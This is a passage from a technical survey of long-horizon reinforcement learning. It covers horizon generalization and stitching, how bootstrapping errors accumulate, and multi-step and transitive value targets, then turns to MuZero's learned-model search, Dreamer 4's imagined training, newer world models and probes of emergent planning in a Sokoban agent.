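The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The policy must be optimal on all short trips, from every starting state, and those trips must cover every state in the world, so the theorem extends the policy only to new combinations of familiar states. The policy must also be planning invariant, because otherwise it can be perfect on trips of H steps and fail on trips of H + 1.

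Real policies lose some success each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction they keep η, and define a policy's "reach" as its success rate summed over all distances. In their worst case, the reach becomes infinite once η is at least 0.5, but a policy with infinite reach can still fail at most long tasks. For example, a policy with η = 0.8 that always succeeds at 10 steps would succeed 51% of the time at 80 steps and 11% of the time at about 10,000. Its reach is infinite because each doubling adds twice as many distances as the one before, while the success rate falls by only 20%.

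On a small navigation task with a table of distances, forcing those distances to obey the triangle inequality produced nearly perfect horizon generalization. With neural networks on the same task, designs that measured ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations had an η of about 0.5, while CMD-1, a method built on a quasimetric, had about 0.8. Policies that gained less from an added planner also tended to generalize further. A policy that acted at random was the exception. It was perfectly planning-invariant because it ignored its goal, but it failed even on short trips, so it had no success to extend to longer ones.

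The researchers then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalized partly, but none perfectly. They also ran tests in a winding maze and with a humanoid body, again training on goals within 10 metres and testing at up to 50. The quasimetric design kept more of its success than a standard design each time the distance to the goal doubled.

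### Moving boxes to unfamiliar places

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question the usual picture of stitching, in which trajectories meet at a shared state. An ant crawling on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. Most realistic tasks are like the fly's, so trajectories rarely share a state. They therefore distinguish exact stitching, where two training trajectories share a waypoint, from generalized stitching, where they don't.

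Its test is a grid on which an agent picks up boxes, carries them and puts them down. No mistake is irreversible, and states are discrete, so the researchers can check whether the agent has seen a state before. They used two tasks:

- In Quarters, all boxes start in one quarter of the board and training asks the agent to move them to an adjacent quarter. The test asks it to move them to the diagonal quarter, which it could do in two familiar moves. This is exact stitching.
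- In Few-to-Many, some boxes already stand on their targets during training, and the agent moves the rest. In the test, it has to move them all. This is generalized stitching.

One experiment on a 6×6 version of Quarters compared DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) with two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive reinforcement learning and C-learning. With one box, DQN was nearly perfect in both training and the test, while both Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. DQN's test performance fell as the number of boxes increased, reaching 0% with four.

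Inspection of the failures showed that the agent was reaching arrangements of boxes that never occurred in training. To avoid these, it has to gather all the boxes in an adjacent quarter before moving any to the final quarter. Carrying even one box there early creates an unseen arrangement, and the number of such arrangements grows quickly with the number of boxes. The doubling theorem assumes that there are no unseen states, so DQN's collapse doesn't contradict it, but it does show how easily a simple task can violate the theorem's conditions.

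Few-to-Many avoids that problem, because the agent can complete the test without leaving familiar arrangements. Monte Carlo methods also stitched in this setting. On a 5×5 grid with three boxes, where training required moving two, most methods did only slightly worse in the test than in training. The TD versions of DQN did almost as well in both. Only a Monte Carlo version of DQN clearly failed, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attributed to poor exploration. Contrastive learning still did well with four boxes after training to move only three. It has no explicit mechanism for joining trajectories, so its network presumably represents similar situations in similar ways.

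Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both TD and Monte Carlo learning. The standard network had two layers of 256 units, and the large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. Bortkiewicz and colleagues report that network size mattered considerably more than the choice between the two learning methods. But they tested size only on Few-to-Many, so their results don't show whether a larger network would let DQN succeed on Quarters.

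These findings conflict less than they appear to with those of Ghugare and colleagues, who found that methods without bootstrapping couldn't stitch and that extra layers didn't help. On Quarters with one box, where two halves share a waypoint as in the earlier mazes, the Monte Carlo methods failed and TD learning succeeded. The methods also differ, since Ghugare and colleagues tested networks that copy actions from fixed recordings, while the Monte Carlo learners here estimate values, use them to choose actions and gather 500 million steps of their own experience. Few-to-Many also favours a network that generalizes across boxes, because moving a third box is much like moving the first two. The findings still conflict on whether TD learning is necessary. It wasn't in Few-to-Many, but no theorem establishes when a Monte Carlo method will stitch.

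The results on Few-to-Many conflict more sharply with those of Myers and colleagues. A quasimetric network learned more slowly, succeeded less often and had a wider gap between training and test than its standard counterpart. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect this is because every trip on their grid takes equally long in both directions, so allowing for asymmetry complicates the network without helping. They didn't test this explanation, which would require a grid with moves that the agent can't undo. For now, the evidence for an advantage of quasimetric networks comes from particular navigation and walking tasks.

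### How small errors add up

Even when the joins work, each one can add an error. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact account for a route of H steps in a world without chance. Let the one-step error eₜ be the amount by which the learned value at step t exceeds the reward plus the learned value at step t + 1. For the true values, this difference is zero. The total error at step t is therefore eₜ plus the total error at step t + 1. Applying this repeatedly until the end of the route, where the value is known, gives:

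total error at step t = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

With discounting, each term is also multiplied by γ once for every step that precedes it. The formula holds for any value network at any point in training. Training reduces the one-step errors, but a low training loss is weak evidence that their sum is small.

Suppose one-step errors have a typical size of 0.1, in a task where rewards are around 1. If the errors all have the same sign, their total grows in proportion to the distance. If they are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the distance.

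| Steps to the end | Same sign, no discount | Random, no discount | Same sign, γ = 0.99 | Random, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.71 |

The errors could realistically all have the same sign. Xu and colleagues mention a network that shrinks all its values towards zero in a task where all rewards are negative, which makes every estimate slightly too high. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can also push values up, because it favours actions whose values the network happens to overestimate.

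Discounting limits the total error, but it also shrinks distant rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that lies 1,000 steps away is worth 0.004 now, far less than the possible error of 10. A discount factor low enough to contain the errors therefore makes the rewards that would justify a long route too small to distinguish from those errors.

An error in the estimated values affects behaviour only if it changes the ranking of actions, so an error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally is harmless. But in long tasks, the true values of different actions often differ by only a tiny fraction of their size. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 1,000 steps away, the right action is worth −1,000 and one that wastes a step is worth −1,001, so the network has to get a difference of one part in a thousand right.

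None of this affected the corridor, because a table can store each value separately and its one-step errors fall to zero. Networks keep some error because they share parameters between states, train for a limited time and compute their targets from a delayed copy of themselves.

### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data and computing power would overcome the problem. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. One robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes, another had to solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. They removed other difficulties as far as they could. The agents received exact positions instead of images, and the recordings covered the needed behaviour well, since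 the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects.

None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them scored zero on the eight cubes. Adding more data often stopped improving success well before the full dataset was used. On the 20-button puzzle, which had five test goals, a TD method called IQL reached the first goal nearly every time and never reached the other four, as measured one million training steps into a run of five million. The same was true whether it trained on 10 million, 100 million or a billion recorded steps.

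The researchers built a "combination lock" to isolate the role of bootstrapping. It is a row of states, each with one correct action that moves the agent forward and one wrong action that sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1. They compared DQN with one-step targets to DQN with 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, and gave each method the data that suited it best. As the locks grew longer, the one-step learner's success fell faster than the 64-step learner's. Both learners fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end.

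This helps explain why larger models helped so little. Park and colleagues enlarged the networks up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters. Some tasks improved somewhat, others stayed flat or got worse, and the eight-cube task remained unsolved. Extra capacity helps a network fit its targets, but the one-step learner already fit them well. The problem was in the targets, each of which contained the error of the next estimate. By the formula above, keeping the total error constant on a route 100 times as long requires one-step errors 10 times smaller if they are random, and 100 times smaller if they share a sign. Park and colleagues also tried transformers, more training, larger batches, lower learning rates and other changes, but none helped on every task. They acknowledge that a much larger network trained very slowly might still succeed.

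Larger networks helped a great deal on the box-moving grid but less on the robot tasks, probably because the robot tasks are much longer. Rearranging three boxes on a 5×5 board takes a few dozen moves at most, whereas the robot tasks take a thousand steps or more. A larger network may be better at recognizing that two experiences fit together without doing much to reduce the errors that build up over a thousand joins.

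Bootstrapping explains only part of the failures. Even with perfect values, a policy has to represent which action suits each combination of state and goal, and this mapping gets more complicated as the goal gets farther away. Park and colleagues therefore also split the policy in two, with one part choosing a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and the other choosing actions to reach it. On the eight cubes, such a policy trained purely by imitation, without a value function, succeeded on about 20% of attempts early in training, and the best method with learned values did no better at that point. Values mattered much more on the 20-button puzzle, where SHARSA, which combines subgoals with multi-step value targets, reached 93% and imitation with subgoals reached 4%, but no method mastered all four tasks.

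### Fewer joins, or better ones

With 64-step targets, a 1,000-step route needs about 16 joins instead of 1,000. But a multi-step target also reflects whatever the recorded agent did along the way. A mistake at step 30 makes the action at step 1 look worse, even though a better agent would not have made that mistake. Xu and colleagues show that this bias can grow in proportion to the length of the route, so no single target length suits all recordings.

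At each step, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning extends a target through the next recorded action only if the value network scores that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise, it stops there and bootstraps.

Xu and colleagues tested the new method on the combination lock, varying the share of recorded sequences that contained a wrong move from 0% to 75%. Targets of 64 steps avoided the build-up of errors when the recordings were clean, but their error grew sharply when the data contained any wrong moves. Wrong moves did not affect one-step targets, but their error rose about a thousandfold as the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. That is far more than expected from the table for a lock eight times as long, so the error at each step must also have grown, perhaps because a million updates were too few for value to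 travel all the way back. The new method had the lowest error at every length.

The method also did better on simulated robots. After a million training steps on recordings and a million more with live practice, it succeeded 74% of the time on six sets of tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, compared with 49% for the best fixed-length alternative. On eight longer manipulation tasks, a version that chooses 25 actions at a time scored 82%, compared with 53% for targets fixed at 100 steps and 46% for targets fixed at 200, though each of these scores comes from a single training run. Very long routes remained hard, and the basic method succeeded only 28% of the time in the giant humanoid maze.

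The successful targets were surprisingly short. On the robot tasks, 77% of them covered a single step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six, so the average was below 1.5 steps. By the researchers' own formula, shorter chains alone would reduce accumulated random error by less than a fifth, which seems unlikely to account for the whole gain. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to choosing which targets to extend, and that fits the numbers better than the idea that their method carries value back in long jumps.

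Another approach turns the doubling argument into a training rule. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a long trip by multiplying the values of its two halves, which is the triangle inequality restated for discounted values. In the best case, a 1,000-step trip needs about 10 rounds of joining instead of 1,000. Earlier versions of this idea had hardly worked outside two-dimensional toy problems, because a search over all possible waypoints tends to pick those whose values the network overestimates. Transitive RL considers only waypoints that lie between the start and the goal on the same recorded trajectory. With this restriction, it beat earlier methods on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. The method applies only to goal-reaching tasks, and the paper mostly assumes deterministic environments.

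Although this rule joins long trips most efficiently, its restriction removes the update that makes stitching possible. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTRL* that if no trajectory contains both the start and the goal, the rule never produces a target for that pair. In the five-state example, the trip from 2 to 4 would get no update, and any success there would depend on the network generalizing from other pairs.

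Chance causes a second problem. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or to a place ten steps away. The rule bases its estimate on the lucky outcome and puts the goal two steps away. With γ at 0.99, the correct value corresponds to about 6.4 steps, and more data doesn't fix the error.

Chowdhury and colleagues repair both faults by adding back a one-step TD target, which averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes and works for any goal in the data, including goals from other trajectories. The product of the two halves still covers long distances where a suitable waypoint exists. The combination had the highest average success rate across nineteen tasks, including some with random outcomes and some that required stitching.

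## Search with a learned model in MuZero and its relatives

When an agent relies on a long chain of value estimates, small errors add up. The agent can rely less on the chain by looking ahead before acting. If it has a learned world model, it can try out sequences of actions in the model and use its value function only to estimate what comes after them.

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, works this way. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. In the board games it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. On Atari it beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 games.

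In Atari, MuZero's search covers only a small part of the period over which rewards count. A value estimate at the end of each simulated line of play covers the rest, so MuZero can act for distant outcomes without searching deeply.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers with no fixed meaning. In Atari, the observations are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
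- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action. It outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and a value.

Only the representation function receives input from the real game. The agent can then apply the dynamics function repeatedly, each time to the hidden state from the previous step. Training requires a hidden state only to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies, so it need not contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen.

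AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the real current position. Deeper in the search, it relies on the network having learned not to propose moves that never occur. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so training treats a finished game as a state that leads only to itself. The predicted value should then stay the same however far the search goes.

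### Building the tree

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current hidden state, each branch is an action, and each node is a predicted hidden state. The tree grows by one node per simulation, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree by choosing the highest-scoring action at each node, until it reaches an action it has not yet tried there.
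2. Expansion. The dynamics function predicts the reward and hidden state that follow from this action. The prediction function then supplies a policy and a value for the new node, which is now a leaf of the tree.
3. Backup. The search combines the predicted rewards along the path with the leaf's value, and updates the average score of every action on the path.

The score used in selection balances what has looked good so far against what the search has neglected:

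score of action a = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(visits to the node) / (1 + visits to a)

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(a) is the probability that the policy function gave to a. The factor c is about 1.25 in a short search. The policy function determines which futures the search examines at all. Suppose the search has visited the root 50 times without trying a certain action, so its Q is still zero. If the action's P is 50%, its score is about 4.4 and the search tries it at once. If its P is 1%, its score is about 0.09 and the search will probably never try it.

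After the simulations, MuZero picks an action at random, giving higher probability to actions the search visited more often. As training goes on, it favours the most visited action more strongly.

### A choice at depth two

For a leaf d steps below the root, the backup gives this estimate of the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈv_d

The r terms are rewards predicted by the dynamics function, and v_d is the value that the prediction function gives to the leaf. This is the n-step target of temporal-difference learning, with simulated rewards in place of real ones. With γ at 0.9, two branches of depth two might compare as follows:

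| Branch | First reward | Second reward | Leaf value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 |

Branch A contains the only reward within the search, but branch B scores higher. All of B's score comes from its leaf value, which estimates rewards that the search never simulated. If that estimate is wrong, the choice may be wrong too, because B scores higher only if its leaf value is above about 3.2.

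A deeper search can correct such an error. Suppose the next simulation extends B by a third step, which brings no reward and ends in a leaf with a value of 3. This path scores 0.729 × 3 = 2.19, so B's average drops to 3.52. If later simulations through B also return 2.19, the fifth of them brings B's average below A's 2.62. Deeper search helps here because the estimates further along the branch are more accurate, and it would make the choice worse if they were less accurate.

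### The three training targets

MuZero trains on records of its own games. It picks a moment in a game, encodes the observations, and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that the agent really took. At the starting point and after each of the five hypothetical steps, training compares the predictions with three targets:

- The target for the reward is the reward that the agent observed.
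- The target for the policy is the share of visits that the search gave to each action at that moment. The policy function thus learns to pick directly what the search would pick.
- The target for the value is a return computed from the rest of the game.

A single loss sums all the errors, and each update adjusts all three functions together. The dynamics function has no target of its own for the next hidden state, so training adjusts it only to improve the predictions of reward, policy and value.

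The value target differs between the two kinds of game. In board games it is the final result, with no discounting, so MuZero learns by Monte Carlo from complete games. Atari games can last 30 minutes, and there the target adds up ten real rewards and then bootstraps:

zₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹Rₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

The last term, νₜ₊₁₀, is the value that the agent's search computed ten steps later. That search ended in its own leaf values, which came from training on still later searches.

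### How much of the distance the search covers

In Atari the discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. Since the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, this is about 22 seconds of play. If rewards arrived at a constant rate, the return would divide between simulated rewards and the leaf value as follows:

| Depth of the leaf | Share from simulated rewards | Share from the leaf value |
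|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 10 steps | 3% | 97% |
| 50 steps | 14% | 86% |
| 333 steps | 63% | 37% |

Training tests the model over five steps. The standard Atari search could reach a depth of at most fifty steps, and only if it spent every simulation on a single line of play. Even then, the leaf value would account for most of the return.

A small share of the return can still determine which action the agent chooses. If a ghost is about to catch Ms. Pac-Man, the branches differ mainly in the next few steps, and the later rewards they share cancel out. Search is well suited to such cases. When two actions differ only after hundreds of steps, the search ends too early to reach the difference, so the leaf values must already reflect it.

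So MuZero learns to account for distant rewards in Atari mostly through bootstrapping, which requires the agent to have received those rewards in some episode. MuZero scored 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where human testers scored about 4,750 and 6,460. Both games are known for rewards that come only after long sequences of correct moves. MuZero probably reached too few of these rewards in training for the value function to have anything to pass back, and a 50-node search can't make up for that. Two earlier programs without a model scored over 2,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, so the game isn't simply too hard for reinforcement learning.

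### Searching longer than in training

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the learned model in longer searches by giving trained agents more time per move. In Go, training used about a tenth of a second per move. MuZero kept getting stronger as the time increased to ten seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. The learned model therefore remained useful in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

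In Atari, by contrast, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and eventually dropped a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. The agent played well even with a single simulation, where the policy function alone picks the action. By the end of training, the policy function had learned most of what search could add.

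Search matters more while the agent is still learning. On Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Another version used only six simulations per move during training, too few to try each of the eight actions once, and still learned to play effectively. Versions trained with more simulations scored considerably higher.

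### What planning contributes

MuZero can use search to compute training targets, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions when tested. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses more systematically by switching them on and off in eight tasks: three Pac-Man-like or Atari games, control of three simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

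| Use of search beyond one step | Median score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from search during training. An agent that trains with search but acts without it scores about nine tenths as high as one that also searches when acting. Search at test time helped much only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

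The search during training can also be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, and the limit made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents trained with two-step trees performed reasonably well, although deeper trees helped.

Two steps can be enough because the improvements accumulate over training. A shallow search finds a slightly better action than the policy function would have picked, and the policy function learns to pick it. The value function then learns the value of this better behaviour, so the next shallow search uses better leaf values. In the six-cell corridor, one-step updates likewise spread value across five cells.

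The Go results are consistent with those of Schrittwieser and colleagues, since a policy can train well with shallow trees and still play better with a deep search. The explanation for Atari is less certain. If an inaccurate model were the main limit on longer searches, replacing the model with the real game simulator should help a lot. Hamrick and colleagues tried this on seven of their tasks and gained only about 2 percentage points at the median. The score on Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information it can't normally see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. In most of these tasks, something other than the model's accuracy seems to limit how much extra search helps.

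One candidate is the value function. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level whether or not the policy function favours it. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. With five simulations in Sokoban, the search tries each of the five possible actions once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did substantially worse than following the policy function without search. Since the simulator made no mistakes, the errors must have come from the leaf values. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function is less reliable after actions the agent rarely takes, because training seldom corrects those estimates. A search that considers every action will eventually find one whose estimated value is much too high.

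### Models that only need to get values right

The model itself has a similar weakness. Because training compares only rewards, values and policies, it pushes MuZero's model towards value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. In the k-step version, the sum of k discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the state reached must be the same in both. Two screens that differ only in the colour of the sky can share a hidden state, so the network doesn't have to represent that difference.

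Value equivalence is defined relative to a set of policies, so a model can be value-equivalent for everything the agent usually does and still be badly wrong about something the agent has never tried. But to find better behaviour by planning, the agent needs accurate predictions for policies it hasn't yet followed.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three deterministic environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a small spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained between 20 and 30 agents in each. They compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with those the environment gave.

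The model's error was close to zero over very short sequences of the agent's usual behaviour, but it grew steadily with length, even within the five or ten steps over which the model was trained. In a test of all possible sequences of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and of eight in the pole-balancing task, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also inaccurate in evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, except in Breakout, where five steps may have been too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

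To find out what the model alone contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the search's leaf values with estimates made by simulating random actions from each leaf with the model. They ran this search both with MuZero's policy function as a guide and without it, treating all actions as equally promising.

Unguided search partly worked for balancing the pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Search guided by the policy function did better than the policy alone in the pole task and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than when the same search used a perfect model. In Breakout, guided search never beat the policy alone. In the pole task, the researchers confirmed that the policy function keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model's predictions are better.

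This was a harsh test, because the simulated futures ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, while training had checked the model over only ten. MuZero normally stops much earlier and uses its value function to estimate what follows, and He and colleagues found that their complete agents did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. The model errors they found by removing the value function add to the value errors that Hamrick and colleagues found when searching with a perfect model. Both kinds of error grow as the search moves away from what the agent usually does. In these tasks, then, MuZero can use search to refine behaviour close to what it already does, but is unlikely to find a long plan made up mostly of unfamiliar actions.

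Training on more varied situations widens the range of situations familiar to the model. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on unseen levels. MuZero did better than a Q-learning agent built to be as similar to it as possible. It improved further when its model was also trained to predict aspects of future observations, which adds information that value equivalence leaves out.

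These changes helped less when the task itself was new. On a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, Anand and colleagues trained agents on 45 tasks and tested them on tasks with different reward functions. A new reward function changes the value of every leaf in the search tree, even if the arm moves as before. MuZero's value function, which accounts for most of how far ahead it looks, is therefore also the part most closely tied to the rewards it trained on.

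### Learning inside imagined rollouts

Dreamer, the agent that found diamonds in Minecraft, uses its model only in training and acts without search. The model also learns to reconstruct what the agent sees, so its hidden states contain more than value equivalence requires.

In the 2023 version, training takes states from recorded play and lets the world model and the policy continue from there for a total of 16 imagined states. The model predicts each reward, and also whether the episode continues. The value function then learns from these imagined rollouts with a blended target:

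Gₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λGₜ₊₁]

Here cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and vₜ is the value estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on further imagined rewards instead of bootstrapping immediately. At the end of the rollout, the target is the value estimate. Hafner and colleagues state that the value function accounts for rewards beyond the 16 states. With γ at 0.997 and the same reward at every step, the first 15 steps contribute about 4% of the return, so Dreamer depends on its value estimates about as much as MuZero does.

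*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which keeps this arrangement and the same discount factor but never plays Minecraft during training. Its world model, with 2 billion parameters, learns from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its policy starts by imitating the players, then practises entirely in imagined rollouts, whose length the paper doesn't specify. At 20 actions per second, the discount factor again gives an effective horizon of about 17 seconds.

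Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games, and was the first agent to do so without practicing in the game itself. Experienced players take about 24,000 actions to get a diamond. Imagined practice raised the share of games in which the agent made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed for a diamond, from 17% to 29%.

Much of the long-range structure in these results came from the researchers, who gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of 25 instructions during the tests, from collecting ten logs to mining a diamond. Each instruction corresponds to a task with its own reward in training. Dreamer 4 had to rely on its value estimates to get from one stage to the next. An imitating agent built on the same kind of world model made an iron pickaxe in 17% of games with task instructions, but in only 0.1% without them.

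A policy trained inside a learned model can also exploit the model's mistakes. Dreamer 4 has two safeguards against this. The first is a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour the policy learned by imitation, which plays much the same role as the policy function that guides MuZero's search. The second is to train the world model on an unselected sample of recordings, although the policy trains partly on recordings selected because the player succeeded. A world model trained on those selected recordings might learn to predict success whatever the agent does.

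### What newer world models change

World models can now predict more steps before they break down, which is the most direct change since MuZero. In one common design for video models, small errors in each generated frame build up over a long sequence. Hafner and colleagues reduced this buildup in Dreamer 4 by training the network to predict the clean frame directly, and by adding a little noise to the earlier frames it works from, so that errors in its own frames disrupt its predictions less. Human players completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside the model, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

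Training on video also lets a model learn about situations for which it has no record of the agent's actions. Dreamer 4's model was trained on recordings from all regions of Minecraft, but with the players' keyboard and mouse inputs only for the ordinary overworld. In the game's two other regions, its predictions of an action's effects still achieved about 76% to 80% of the accuracy gained by training with all the inputs. This partly addresses the weakness that He and colleagues found in MuZero, although the test measured the quality of predicted images over 16 frames and not whether an agent could plan with them.

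A good score doesn't show that an agent's model is accurate over longer stretches. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) examined a Dreamer agent that had learned to make a simulated figure walk well. It compared the agent's imagined rollouts of 16 and 64 steps with the physics simulator, and argues that they continue the visible motion without reproducing the forces behind it. The policy can still do well if its training uses only short rollouts and relies on the value function to estimate later rewards.

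A fixed rollout length is a crude compromise if the model's reliability varies from state to state. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, propose estimating how typical each imagined state is of the data, and using this to decide where an imagined return stops counting the model's rewards and switches to a value estimate. Stopping early avoids errors in the model but relies more on the value function, so the method can help only where the value function is more accurate than the model.

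Another approach is to plan in larger steps. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The upper model proposes states that the agent could reach within a fixed distance, which the planner links into a route. The lower model finds the actions that lead from each state to the next. On navigation and manipulation tasks, this method performed 135% better than planning with a single model, and it produced long plans from short recorded segments. The gain comes largely from making fewer predictions per plan, much as longer value targets reduce the number of joins. Unlike a leaf value, the upper model also specifies the intermediate states, so the search covers more of the distance.

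World models are also used for tasks that consist of text and computer screens. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) describes language models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. They learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains. Agents that trained in these simulated environments improved more than agents that trained only in real ones. As with Dreamer, the benefit came from using the model during training.

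Lookahead at the moment of acting has been less successful in at least one such setting. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, including a version of WebDreamer. The agent proposes three actions, and a language model imagines several steps following each one and scores the results. This added little when the agent already had a tutorial for the task, probably because the tutorial gives the order of the steps, as the list of instructions did for Dreamer 4.

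## Planning inside networks that were given no model

MuZero plans because its designers wrote a search procedure and trained a model for it to search. An agent with neither might still learn to plan, if planning earns more reward and its network can do the computation. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested this with model-free reinforcement learning, which trains no separate world model.

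The main test was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that Hamrick and colleagues also used for MuZero. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets, and because it can't pull them, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels. In the same setup, an agent with a built-in model for imagining the future solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%.

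Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. Their agent learned from fairly few levels, coped with unfamiliar ones, and solved more when it had time to compute before its first move. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

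- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

The definition allows any way of predicting consequences, so an agent doesn't need a separate world model. It excludes an agent that has only learned a good reaction to each position, and one that represents its future moves but doesn't use them to decide how to act.

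The agent has the same design as the one from 2019. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. That state is laid out like the 8×8 board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times. These extra passes, called ticks, give it more computation but no new information. The design doesn't specify a search, although its grid-shaped memory suits a grid-shaped puzzle.

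The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. An episode ended when the agent solved the level or after 115 to 120 steps. After training for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

### Reading the plan with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers without changing the network. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. The probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the network probably already holds the information in a readily usable form.

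Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right, or never again in this episode. The correct answers come from what happens later in the episode. The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, and have 160 weights.

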